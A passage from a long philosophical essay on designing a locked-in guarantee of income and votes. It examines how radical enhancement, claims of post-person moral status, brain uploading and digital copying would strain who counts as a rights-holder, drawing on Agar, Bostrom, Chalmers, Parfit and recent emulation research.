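- *Rechecked status*: the enforcer tests everyone at intervals and protects whoever passes at the time.

Permanent status lets Mara accept a treatment without worrying that she will lose the income and the vote. In Hohfeld's terms, she has an immunity against losing her claim. But permanent status protects only people who once qualified. If Mara's daughter receives all thousand changes as an embryo, she may never have been human in the drafter's sense, and so may have no status to keep. Permanent status therefore needs a descent rule to cover the children of enhanced people.

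Under Brennan's own proposal, this could happen to a whole generation. He wants society to reach radical enhancement through moderate steps, with long pauses and a democratic decision before each. No step should take anyone far beyond their own starting point, which doctors would measure at the age of two or later. Parents would have to accept some of the changes for their children before birth or in infancy. Brennan thinks this does little damage to a child's identity, because people on average remember nothing from before their third birthday. Later generations would be born beyond the guarantee's limit if it were set at the present human range, but nobody in this scheme would cross a limit set relative to their own starting point.

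A bounded rule also needs a reason for where it sets the limit. The limit could be the line between treating disease and improving on health. *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* (Cherry and Fan, 2026) describes critics who accept biotechnology for treatment but reject it for enhancement. But a vaccine gives healthy people a resistance they never had, so it would count as an enhancement. The limit could instead be any ability that no unenhanced human could have. Brennan points out that this would include a 10-foot vertical jump, nearly twice the record he cites, which hardly seems a reason to stop counting someone as human.

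If people lose protection when they are enhanced past a certain line, they will stop just short of it, wherever it is. Mara might refuse an implant that would save her from dementia because it would put her over the line. People who depend on the guaranteed income could not afford to cross, so radical enhancement would become a privilege of the wealthy, and those who chose it would be a powerful group with no stake in the guarantee. If parents had a child enhanced past the line, the child would have no protection, while the parents would keep theirs.

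Rechecking is more forgiving, since Mara could have an implant removed and qualify again. It also lets the enforcer correct a bad decision at the next test. But nobody's protection would ever be secure, since a child who passed at five might fail at thirty. Whoever wrote or ran the test would have power over everyone. A test of mental abilities could also exclude people whose abilities had declined. Mara would have a reason to hide her changes, and the enforcer would have a reason to search her body for them.

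Permanent status with a descent rule is the best protection against wrongful exclusion. But it means the class of rights-holders will eventually include some people who are far more powerful than the rest and may not be content with an equal share.

### Could enhanced people matter more than everyone else?

Philosophers have debated whether enhancement could produce *post-persons*, beings whose moral status is higher than ours. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Nicholas Agar (2012) sets out the debate and argues that it could. His main opponent is Allen Buchanan, who argued in 2009 that personhood is a threshold. On the account he favours, a person is a being who can reason about what to do, answer for its actions and hold others to account. Some people do this better than others, but we don't give them a higher moral status for it. Buchanan therefore thought that enhancing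 these abilities would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". He added that nobody had described what a higher threshold would be like.

Buchanan also regarded persons as inviolable, which seems to leave no room for a higher status. Jeff McMahan replied that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people would accept the sacrifice of a few workers at a nuclear power plant if nothing else could save a whole town. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person to save *N* others, for some large *N*. A being would have a higher status than ours if it were wrong to kill it even to save *N* of us. This shows that the idea of a higher status makes sense, but not that anyone could have that status.

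Thomas Douglas distinguished two kinds of threshold. Above a *strong* threshold, no improvement in the relevant abilities changes a being's status. Above a *weak* one, moderate improvements make no difference but much larger ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school that puts students into beginner, intermediate and advanced classes. Two students can differ a good deal and still both be in the intermediate class. If the whole present human range counts as moderate, both kinds of threshold imply that all of us are equal, so we can't infer from our equality which kind we are above.

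Agar argues that there is probably a status higher than ours, because reasoning can improve without limit. We already recognise three levels: rocks have no status, sheep and other sentient animals have some, and persons have more. He concedes that we can't describe the next level, but he would expect this, because anyone who fully understood the kind of reasoning it required would already be capable of that reasoning.

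Three levels are not much to generalise from, and the pattern may not support Agar's conclusion. Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and persons differ from sheep because they can answer for what they do. Each step added a new kind of ability rather than more of an old one. Mara has a much better memory and perhaps much better judgment, but these are improvements to abilities she already had.

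Agar also says that we should defer to sincere beings of superior intellect about who has a higher status, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999... equals 1. An enforcer that followed this advice would let enhanced people decide their own status. Unlike mathematicians, who have no stake in the value of 0.999..., post-persons would gain a great deal from being recognized as such. The enforcer would also have to judge the sincerity of people cleverer than the ones it was protecting.

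### Agar's case against creating post-persons

Agar thinks post-persons are possible but that it would be wrong to risk creating them. He assumes they would treat us exactly as morality allows, and argues that morality would allow them to do terrible things to us. At present we may sacrifice a person in a supreme emergency but not for a mere benefit, such as a new medicine. One explanation is that persons can reason, and we could still reason if post-persons existed. Agar prefers the explanation that persons have the highest status of anyone involved. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we do lethal experiments on monkeys to treat human diseases, so he infers that a lower being may be sacrificed for a higher one's benefit. Post-persons descended from humans might find us ideal subjects for their medical research.

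Agar doubts that we would get enough in return. Monkeys used in Parkinson's research do not go on the waiting list for the treatments. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, he concludes that we should avoid creating beings whose needs would take precedence over ours.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds a gap in this reasoning. Our existence harms monkeys partly because we mistreat them, but Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is with monkeys in a world where humans always behave justly, and those monkeys might not be worse off because of us. Douglas also asks us to imagine a godlike observer deciding whether to add humans to a world of other animals. The animals would suffer, but creating humans would not obviously be wrong, since many human lives are rich and fulfilling. If post-persons began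 as ordinary people like Mara, they would also benefit from the change themselves. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) likewise objects that Agar's argument favours ordinary persons.

Agar's preferred explanation is the weakest part of his case. If killing a person for a benefit is wrong because of what that person is, it is still wrong after someone more impressive comes to exist. The makers of a guarantee can also forbid the enforcer to let anyone sacrifice a beneficiary to benefit someone else, whatever the moral status of either, without waiting for philosophers to agree.

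The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, describes three ways in which a being might come to matter more than a human:

- It might have much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, reason or the ability to flourish.
- It might have a valuable property that we can't even conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency.
- It might split, merge or overlap with others, so that the rule of one person, one point no longer gives a clear total.

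Mara's changes are of the first kind. Schwitzgebel's main doubt about this kind is that we don't give extra consideration to people who feel joy and suffering more intensely than their neighbours. But he adds that a being could deserve more weight in practice even with equal formal status. Utilitarians can count equal interests equally and still usually save a human before a mouse, because the human has richer experiences to lose. An enforcer told only to give everyone "equal consideration" could reason the same way and send most of the money to whoever enjoyed it most. The text should therefore promise equal votes and a minimum standard of living rather than equal consideration.

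### Rawls's range property

People who want to keep everyone above a threshold equal often use an idea from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Two points inside a circle may be at different distances from its centre, but neither is more inside the circle than the other. Rawls called being inside the circle a *range property*. He thought that equality among persons rests on a similar property, which a being has if it has at least a minimum capacity to form a view of what is good in life and to have a sense of justice. Mara may have far more of both capacities than her neighbour, but if both meet the minimum, they have the property equally.

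*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that any such minimum is arbitrary. If the threshold is 5 on some scale of ability, why should a being at 5 have full status and one at 4.9 not? Defenders usually answer that the threshold is vague, like the line between short and tall, but a vague zone also has edges, and the same question arises there. Water freezes at a definite temperature because of its chemistry, and an exam has a pass mark because somebody chose one. Neither explanation works for moral status, because nature doesn't supply a threshold and one that people chose could reflect their prejudices.

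The paper concludes that crossing the threshold should raise a being's status only moderately, and that two beings on opposite sides should differ greatly in status only if they are far from it. In its example, a dolphin is at 4 and a three-year-old child is at 6. On the usual view the child matters far more, although the two are close together and the threshold could as easily have been at 4. If the child instead matters only slightly more than the dolphin, then either adults have the same status as the child, and so matter only slightly more than dolphins, or they matter far more than dolphins, and so more than the child.

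This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that all humans are equal and far above every other animal, but less of one for the guarantee. Two of the three versions of the theory that the paper sketches treat everyone above the lower limit as equal, so an arbitrary limit doesn't make Mara superior to her neighbour. The people who make a guarantee, like those who set an exam, may also choose a limit for practical reasons. They can cover babies by birth and descent, so that no child has to pass a test of ability.

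A better objection from enhanced people would be to ask why differences in ability affect status below the line but not above it. Rawls's circle illustrates equality within a range but doesn't explain why morality should work that way. There is still a good practical reason for the guarantee to give all its beneficiaries equal rights, even if Agar is right that post-persons could exist. If status rose with ability, someone would have to rank all the beneficiaries, and the most able would be best placed to control the ranking.

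### Proposals to stop or slow enhancement

In 2002, the American legal scholars George Annas and Lori Andrews and their colleague Rosario Isasi proposed a treaty to ban reproductive cloning and inheritable changes to human genes. They feared that such changes would create a separate species. Its members might regard ordinary humans as inferior and enslave or kill them, or ordinary humans might attack first.

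Nick Bostrom answered them in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005). He thought humans were unlikely to split into separate species and expected a range of differently enhanced people who would overlap with the unenhanced. He pointed out that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already band together and enslave the shortest 10 per cent, but do not. He argued that enhanced people can have dignity without taking it from anyone else, and that societies have shown this by extending rights to groups they once excluded.

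Bostrom is right that if enhanced and unenhanced people overlap along a range, there are no obvious sides for people to take in a conflict. His comparison with height is less reassuring, because tall people need short people's work and could not easily resist a court or an army. Radically enhanced people might not need anyone else's work and might be able to resist any court or army. A locked-in guarantee can help only if its enforcer remains more powerful than any person it protects.

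James Hughes (2026) also defends human enhancement in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*. He was one of four targets of Agar's 2010 book, which warned that radically enhanced people would become an alien ruling class. Hughes replies that people have been enhancing themselves continuously since they mastered fire, and that eyeglasses, vaccines and cochlear implants created no group with separate interests. He imagines a woman who receives a neural prosthesis for dementia and then a gene therapy that slows her ageing. She is still someone's daughter, and she still votes and pays taxes. Hughes argues that people like her arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and fund.

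Hughes thinks Agar's fears do fit superintelligent machines, which he says are arriving all at once with interests and powers that even their builders don't understand. He proposes a "conservative immigration policy" under which these machines could gain legal and political personhood, but only as their values and behaviour earn our trust. He denies that this is prejudice against machines, because he would judge any newcomer by whether it can live with us in rough equality under a morality both sides understand.

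Hughes's argument supports treating Mara and an unfamiliar machine differently at the start. It doesn't show that Mara will still share her neighbours' interests after a thousand changes, since small changes can add up to a large one. Hughes describes billionaires as people with superhuman powers who already see their interests as separate from everyone else's. If they can buy each enhancement first, their interests could diverge further, even if each step is small. His case for gradual enhancement therefore depends on governments making the changes widely available.

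Current medicine is far from producing anyone like Mara. In May 2025 Kiran Musunuru and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they had treated a baby with a gene editor designed for him alone. It corrected a single faulty letter of DNA in his liver cells, and his children will not inherit the correction. In January 2025 Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated from a model in *Nature* that editing a small number of gene variants in embryos could greatly reduce the risk of several common diseases. Inheritable editing is already possible, since the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, but nobody has shown that it is safe. In May 2025 three professional bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on inheritable editing.

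Brain implants have mostly replaced lost abilities. Erin Kunz and colleagues reported in *Cell* in August 2025 that implants could decode sentences that paralysed people silently imagined, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. This could be life-changing for someone who can't speak, but talking works better for a healthy person. The implant company Neuralink reported 21 trial participants in January 2026. None of this work shows that doctors can raise intelligence or memory far beyond the human range. But the makers of the guarantee are assumed to have a superintelligence, which could speed up the research.

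A ban on inheritable changes would not stop Mara, whose changes began in adulthood. A permanent ban could also prevent families from getting rid of a hereditary disease. The makers could leave the question to ordinary law, which can renew or drop a moratorium as the evidence changes. The guarantee should cover children born in breach of any such law, just as it should cover children born in breach of a birth limit.

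### Unequal needs and unequal abilities

A minimum standard of living becomes harder to define when people's bodies differ greatly. Suppose a decent life costs $40,000 a year for an unenhanced person and $400,000 for a radically enhanced one, whose implants need power, repairs and replacement parts. If 1 per cent of beneficiaries are enhanced, meeting everyone's needs costs 9 per cent more than if none were. If half are enhanced, it costs five and a half times as much.

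Some enhanced people might instead need less. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) connects moral status with vulnerability, so people who became very hard to harm might have a lower status. Under the guarantee, this could mean smaller payments to someone who never falls ill. But enhancement can also create new vulnerabilities. Brennan gives the example of smartphones, which let us look up almost anything but also let thieves on the other side of the world steal from us. Someone with a brain implant may be immune to dementia but vulnerable to hackers.

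The makers could set the floor at the cost of a decent unenhanced life and add whatever a person needs to survive. They could require anyone who buys an optional enhancement to pay for its upkeep in advance, so that people don't choose expensive bodies at everyone else's expense. A child whose parents chose the enhancement should get the upkeep regardless, and the parents should pay what they can.

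The vote is harder to protect, because people who keep it may become unable to use it well. The bioethicist Daniel Wikler asked in 2009 whether civil liberties depend on people having roughly equal mental abilities. Many societies limit the right of people with serious cognitive disabilities to make contracts or manage money, on the grounds that they can't do so competently. But competence depends partly on how difficult society makes these tasks. If most people became much cleverer, they might design contracts, markets and laws that people with today's abilities couldn't follow, and then restrict those people's liberties for the same reason.

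*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas, 2015) applies a similar argument to politics. Adults exclude children from voting and run institutions that some cognitively disabled people cannot understand. If this is permissible, superenhanced people might have the right to build a political system too sophisticated for us to understand, even though it would shut us out.

The comparison with children is limited because children grow up and get the vote, whereas unenhanced people might be excluded for life. Brennan would let those who had fallen behind catch up through radical enhancement, after a health assessment and with their full consent. He compares their decision to voluntary euthanasia, because such a large change might end their old identity. People should not have to accept that risk to keep their political rights. If competence depends on how complicated the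 majority makes its institutions, the majority could simplify at least some of them.

Even if a locked-in guarantee stops enhanced people from abolishing unenhanced people's right to vote, it can't by itself stop them from making those votes useless. The guarantee's makers could require any proposal affecting basic rights to come with an explanation that an ordinary adult can follow, and let unenhanced people block any proposal that lacks one. This veto might slow down good decisions as well as bad ones, so it should cover only the rights in the guarantee and leave enhanced people free to run more complicated institutions among themselves.

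## Whether an uploaded person keeps the original's rights

The enforcer can trace a radically enhanced person's body back to the day the guarantee first covered them, but an upload has no such body. Suppose Ines, a beneficiary with a fatal illness, pays a clinic to scan her brain and run an emulation of it after her death. The emulation remembers her life and asks for her income, her vote and her house. The enforcer has to decide whether the emulation is Ines, a new person or not a person at all.

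### How uploading would work

The most developed proposal has four steps:

- *Preserve.* A clinic fixes the brain's structure before it decays. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, chemicals lock the tissue in place and cold storage keeps it that way. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* reports that the method preserved rabbit and pig brains in fine detail, though it cannot make a brain work again.
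- *Scan.* Machines cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice and produces a *connectome*, a map of the connections between them.
- *Model.* Programmers represent each neuron with equations and adjust them until the model neurons behave like recordings of living ones.
- *Run.* A computer runs the model and links it to a virtual or robotic body, which supplies sights, sounds and signals such as hormones.

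*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a computer model of a brain as an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Nobody has yet made a faithful emulation of any animal. The table gives the report's figures for how much of each nervous system scientists have mapped and how much they have recorded neuron by neuron.

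| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | All, in about ten worms | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All, in both sexes | Tens of thousands |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About 1 million |
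| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 from one probe |

Even in the human sample, reviewers had fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 cells. Maps are getting cheaper, from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 per neuron for recent maps of small animals. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts that software will take over most of the checking. It estimates that a first mouse map would then cost a few hundred million dollars and a first human map about $100 billion, with later human maps costing tens of billions each. Very few people could afford to upload at that price.

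Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its structure because it requires a living brain. Light doesn't penetrate far into brain tissue, and electrodes damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that anyone emulating a human brain would have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons at about 1/120 of real speed, and *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator that handles 100 trillion connections. But the Fudan team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, so their model has as many neurons as a person but isn't a copy of anyone's brain. A project that Stanford University announced in November 2026 won't produce a copy either. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), it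 will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, and such imaging cannot pick out individual neurons.

Forecasts differ widely. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts a working digital twin of the human brain about twenty years away. Neuroscientists who answered a survey in late 2024 expected to wait much longer. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, received answers from 33 memory specialists and 279 people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Their median estimates were:

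- a 40 per cent chance that a well-preserved brain holds enough information, in theory, for an emulation that reproduces the original's long-term memory;
- a 62 per cent chance if scientists had also recorded that brain's cells during life;
- even odds of an emulated worm by 2045, an emulated mouse by 2065 and an emulated human by 2125.

Only 12 per cent of the specialists and 7 per cent of the others replied, so people already interested in the subject may be over-represented. A superintelligence could also make these dates far too late.

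### Three questions in one word

"Every human" makes the enforcer answer three questions about Ines's emulation at once. Is it conscious? Is it Ines? Is it human in the sense that the guarantee uses? The answers can differ:

- A patient in a permanent coma is not conscious but is still human, and most people would say that the patient is still the same person.
- If the scan missed many of Ines's memories and engineers filled the gaps with data from other people, the result might be conscious without being Ines.
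- If the scan was perfect and Ines really does wake up in the computer, she is conscious and she is Ines. But she is no longer human under a species definition, because she is not a living organism.
- A guarantee that counts every emulation of a human brain as human would cover the patched-together mind, although it has never been anyone before.

Each of Ines's claims depends on a different question. Protection from suffering depends on whether the emulation can suffer. A claim to own Ines's house depends on whether the emulation is Ines. If the emulation is a new person, it can have its own income and vote only if "human" in the guarantee includes it.

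### Could an upload be conscious?

According to *functionalism*, having a mind depends on how a system works rather than on what it is made of. Pain, for example, is any state that damage normally causes and that leads to distress and avoidance. Bostrom and Shulman hold a view of this kind, so they expect a sufficiently faithful emulation to be conscious.

The philosopher David Chalmers supported this conclusion in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) with an argument about gradual replacement. Imagine that surgeons replace Ines's neurons one at a time with chips, each of which responds to every signal exactly as the old neuron did. The remaining neurons can't tell the difference, so her behaviour never changes. By the end, her whole brain is silicon. If silicon cannot support consciousness, hers must have disappeared in one of two ways:

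- It vanished suddenly, in which case a single neuron made the difference between a full mental life and none.
- It faded. Halfway through, she could barely see red, yet she sincerely insisted that it was as vivid as ever, and nothing was wrong with her reasoning.

Chalmers found both possibilities implausible and concluded that Ines's consciousness would stay the same. Critics can accept the second possibility, because the chips preserve everything that produces her speech. She would go on reporting vivid colours whether or not she still saw them.

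John Searle argued in 1980 that running the right program is never enough to produce a mind. He saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to think than to expect a simulated rainstorm to get anyone wet. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes that copies the pattern of firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In Searle's view, the brain's biological powers produce consciousness, much as the stomach's produce digestion. Functionalists reply that the whole system might understand Chinese even if no part of it does. They add that a simulated calculator really adds, so the dispute is over whether simulating a brain likewise produces real consciousness.

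The neuroscientist Anil Seth develops the biological view in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). He argues that brains evolved to keep bodies alive and that conscious experience probably arises from that function. He also doubts that anyone could build the chips in Chalmers's story. A computer keeps its software separate from its hardware, but a neuron's signalling is closely tied to its chemistry and metabolism, so a chip that did everything a neuron does might itself have to be alive.

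Integrated information theory offers a third answer, that consciousness depends on a machine's physical structure. Its supporters conclude that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran. Other hardware might support more, so on this theory the enforcer would have to inspect the computer as well as the program. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it allows two minds that do exactly the same things to differ in consciousness.

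Chalmers's argument is persuasive about a perfect copy, but the first uploads would probably be imperfect. As Zanichelli and colleagues point out, nobody knows which details an emulation needs, and current models leave out most of the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Even a convinced functionalist should therefore doubt that a crude emulation is conscious. The enforcer would have no accepted test for whether Ines's emulation is conscious.

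### Would the upload be Ines?

Under *psychological* theories, which go back to John Locke, a later person is Ines if overlapping chains of memory, intention and character link that person to her. Most versions also require these links to have the right kind of cause, so a stranger who happened to have identical memories would not be Ines. An emulation can meet this requirement because its memories come from her brain through the scan.

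*Animalism* is the view that each of us is a human organism, the view DeGrazia took about embryos. Eric Olson defended it in *The Human Animal* (1997). If surgeons moved the thinking part of Ines's brain into another head, Olson would say that Ines stayed behind, alive but unable to think. A scan transfers no living tissue, so on his view she would not move with it either. A related view holds that Ines goes wherever her living brain goes, which also rules out survival through a scan.

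Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is that somebody continues your psychology, whether or not that person is you. He imagined a machine that records his body and builds a replica on Mars, but leaves the original on Earth with a failing heart. The replica is not him, but Parfit thought that dying while the replica lived on would be about as good as ordinary survival.

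The theories give different results depending on how the person is uploaded. *Destructive* uploading destroys the brain during the scan. *Gradual* uploading replaces the brain piece by piece while the person stays awake. *Non-destructive* uploading, which is far beyond any existing technology, would scan the brain and leave the person alive.

| Theory | Destructive | Gradual | Non-destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
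| Psychological continuity | Ines survives as the upload | Ines survives | Ines is still in her body, and most versions need an extra rule to exclude the upload |
| Animalism | Ines dies | Ines survives only as long as her organism does | Ines is still in her body, and the upload is someone new |
| Parfit's view | What matters survives | What matters survives | What matters continues in both |

In a 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers showed that two of these methods support opposite conclusions about destructive uploading. Suppose gradual replacement preserves Ines when it takes a year. It is hard to see why it would kill her if it took an hour or a second, and at that speed it looks much like a destructive scan. But suppose a scan leaves Ines alive and the upload wakes up while she is still there. The upload's existence would not persuade her to let herself be killed, and killing her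 would hardly turn the upload into her.

Philosophers lean towards the second conclusion. David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 academic philosophers in 2020 and asked some of them whether a person survives having their brain replaced by a digital emulation. About 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies, and about 28 per cent favoured survival. On a separate question, about 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman side with the minority on survival, and compare waking as an emulation to waking from a coma.

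There is less research on what other people think. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) ran four studies with nearly a thousand participants. People who knew more science fiction were more approving of uploading, and people who were more sensitive to sexual disgust condemned it more. *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* describes a survey of 334 US doctors about whether brain preservation could work and whether it is ethical. None of these surveys asked whether an upload should keep the original person's property or right to vote.

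A drafter can avoid much of the dispute by writing a rule of succession. The text could direct the enforcer to treat a verified emulation as the person it came from once that person has died, without claiming that the two are identical. It would need a further rule for cases where one person leaves two emulations. An animalist would object that the succession rule gives Ines's vote to a stranger, but could still accept it while denying that she survived, because the makers of a guarantee may promise a vote to a new being. Her house is easier to deal with than her vote, which she could not leave to anyone. If the law allowed emulations to own property, she could leave the house to her emulation in her will.

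### Discrimination by substrate and by origin

Bostrom and Shulman offer their principles of substrate and ontogeny non-discrimination mainly to stop digital minds from becoming an "abused subordinate caste". If Ines's emulation has the same functions and conscious experience that she had, the substrate principle forbids ranking it lower because it runs on silicon, and the ontogeny principle forbids doing so because it was created from a scan rather than born.

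They allow two possible exceptions. On Warren's view, an upload whose family still loves it might rank above an identical one that nobody knows. On Kagan's, a badly damaged emulation of Ines might rank above a simple program with the same abilities, because a slightly better scan would have produced a normal adult mind.

Both principles apply only if the two beings have the same conscious experience, so someone who agrees with Searle can accept them and still give uploads no status. The principles rule out prejudice against conscious machines, but they don't show that any machine is conscious. An opponent could also deny that an upload has the same functions as a person, since it can pause, run faster or restore itself from a backup. If any such difference made the principles inapplicable, they would protect nobody. A drafter should therefore ask whether a difference matters to the right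 in question. For example, an upload's ability to pause doesn't affect whether torturing it is wrong, but its ability to copy itself does matter to voting rights.

Conceding that a society may need to narrow the principles to get a framework most people will accept creates a further problem, because majorities have often used that reason to keep others subordinate. A locked-in guarantee should state any such restriction and its purpose, so that the enforcer can't invent new ones.

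Nor can the principles settle who owns the house, since an exact duplicate of Ines would share her moral status but not her property.

### Proving where a program came from

In 1556 a man arrived in the French village of Artigat and claimed to be Martin Guerre, who had disappeared eight years earlier. He knew so much about Guerre's life that Guerre's wife and sisters accepted him. He lived as Guerre for about three years, until a quarrel over family property led to a trial. The court was close to believing him when the real Guerre appeared.

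AI has made imitation much easier. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had trained GPT-3, an early language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions. Experts on Dennett's work then picked his answer from a set of five only 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In May 2025 a court in Arizona watched an AI video in which Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead, forgave his killer in words written by Pelkey's sister.

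A chatbot that imitates Ines would not derive from her brain, however well it talked. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make up something plausible. A true emulation would remember the event or say that it couldn't. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

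Lifelike movement is no better proof of a successful upload than lifelike talk. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed and fed, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model sent only simple commands, such as "go forward", to a virtual body that could already walk. A short script of rules could have produced much the same video. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes a clearer test, in which Bing Wen Brunton's team made a virtual fly walk by connecting its body to a simulated worm's nervous system and using machine learning to translate between them.

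The enforcer should therefore look at how someone made the program as well as at what it does. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- *The tissue.* Independent witnesses attend the scan, match the brain's DNA to Ines and keep a sample.
- *The file.* The clinic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the scan that day. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.
- *The model.* A second laboratory builds an emulation from the same scan, and inspectors compare the two.
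- *The activity.* If doctors recorded some of Ines's neurons during her life, the emulated neurons should respond in the same way.
- *The memories.* Ines leaves sealed answers to private questions before she dies.

The last kind is the weakest, because a real upload may forget the answers and a thief may read them. Inspectors also need a record of every later change to the program, since a company could edit a genuine scan of Ines to make it support the company's favoured party. The inspection would expose her most private thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital inspector that examines everything, reports only whether it found a violation and then discards its memories.

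There are no agreed standards for this yet. After the fly video, Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, called for researchers to define what would count as success. Even perfect evidence that the program came from Ines's brain would not settle whether it was conscious, and Searle would still say that it was not.

### What each mistake would cost

Suppose Ines has survived and is conscious, but the enforcer rejects her as a rights-holder. The clinic now owns her file and can pause her, alter her, sell her labour or delete her, and her heirs take the house. If only beneficiaries can appeal, she cannot challenge the decision. Donald Miller, a living man, faced a milder version of this problem. In 2013 he asked an Ohio court to overturn a 1994 ruling that he was dead. The judge refused, even though Miller was in the courtroom, because state law allowed only three years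 to challenge such a ruling.

If the program isn't conscious but the enforcer accepts it as Ines, her heirs never inherit, and whoever maintains the software controls her vote. One such program would do little damage. But if eight billion people live eighty years each, 100 million die every year, and if each left behind one voting program that never expired, there would be as many programs as living people after eighty years. If the programs were conscious, the electorate would just be much older, but if they weren't, the companies running them would control half the votes.

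The makers can reduce both risks by granting different protections at different times. As soon as somebody presents a plausible claim, the enforcer could forbid anyone to delete, alter or mistreat the program, and could pay its storage and running costs directly. This would protect Ines if she is conscious and give a fraudster no cash. The enforcer could hold her house in trust until inspectors confirmed that the program came from her brain. The program would then receive the full income and any property she had left it. It would get the vote last, after inspectors had also confirmed that nobody else controlled it.

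This arrangement would leave honest claimants without a vote while they waited. Officials who disliked uploads could make them wait forever, so the text should set a deadline and let an independent tribunal decide any case still unresolved by then. The tribunal should presume that the program is genuine if the clinic or the state lost the records.

The makers must also decide what an upload has to prove before it can vote. If they require proof of consciousness, uploads might never get the vote, because no accepted test for consciousness exists. If they require only proof of origin and independence, and Searle or Seth is right, programs that aren't conscious could get the vote. Makers who cannot accept either risk could make the welfare protections permanent and leave the vote to later law, which can respond to new evidence. Uploads would then depend on an electorate that excluded them, as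 women did before they could vote.

Gradual uploading makes it harder to justify making uploads wait for their rights. If surgeons replace Ines's brain with hardware over ten years, she never dies or applies for anything, and under permanent status she remains a voter throughout. Her neighbour could undergo a destructive scan and end up with the same kind of mind on the same kind of hardware. The ontogeny principle implies that the two have equal moral status. The enforcer may reasonably ask the neighbour for more evidence that he is the same person, because nobody watched him continue from day to day. Once he provides it, he should have the same rights as Ines.

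## How to count digital copies for votes and welfare

Suppose the enforcer accepts Ines's emulation and gives it her income and vote. An engineer then copies the file and starts it on a second computer. Two minds now remember her childhood, and both claim her income and vote. A rule that treats an emulation as the person it came from doesn't settle what each should receive when there are two.

Derek Parfit raised the same difficulty without computers. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagined that he was one of identical triplets. An accident ruins his body and his brothers' brains, and surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother's body. He assumed that either half could support his whole mind. Two men wake up, each with his memories and character, and each sure that he is Parfit. One could say three things about what happened to him:

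- *He is neither man.* But if only one transplant had worked, he would have survived, and it is odd that a second success should kill him.
- *He is one of them.* But nothing makes either man a better candidate than the other.
- *He is both.* But then the first man is the second man, which can't be right if one is asleep while the other plays tennis.

Parfit thought the first description was the best, but that the choice hardly mattered, because dividing would be about as good for him as ordinary survival. This might reassure Ines, but the enforcer still has to decide how many votes the emulations get. If only *the same person* as an existing beneficiary can vote, the two emulations get no votes on the first description and one vote between them on the others. The enforcer could give the vote to whichever emulation was running first, but an engineer can defeat that rule by pausing the upload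 and starting two copies at the same instant.

The philosopher David Lewis replied to Parfit in 1976 that two people had existed all along, sharing one body until the split. On his view, Ines was two people even as a child if somebody copies her eighty years later. An enforcer can't register voters that way, because it would have to know who will be copied later.

### When copies become different people

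One answer is that copies are different people from the moment they start, because if someone hurts one, the other doesn't feel it. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, so mistreating both copies would be twice as bad as mistreating one, even if their thoughts were identical.

Another answer is that copies never become different people. Ines at eighty differs far more from Ines at twenty than two copies differ from each other on their first day, yet the law treats her as one person. Bostrom and Shulman use this comparison to suggest that closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, such as intellectual property or a reputation. But two copies could both want to vote in the same election, which the young Ines and the old Ines never could. And if one copy commits a murder ten years after the split, it would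 be unjust to imprison the other for it.

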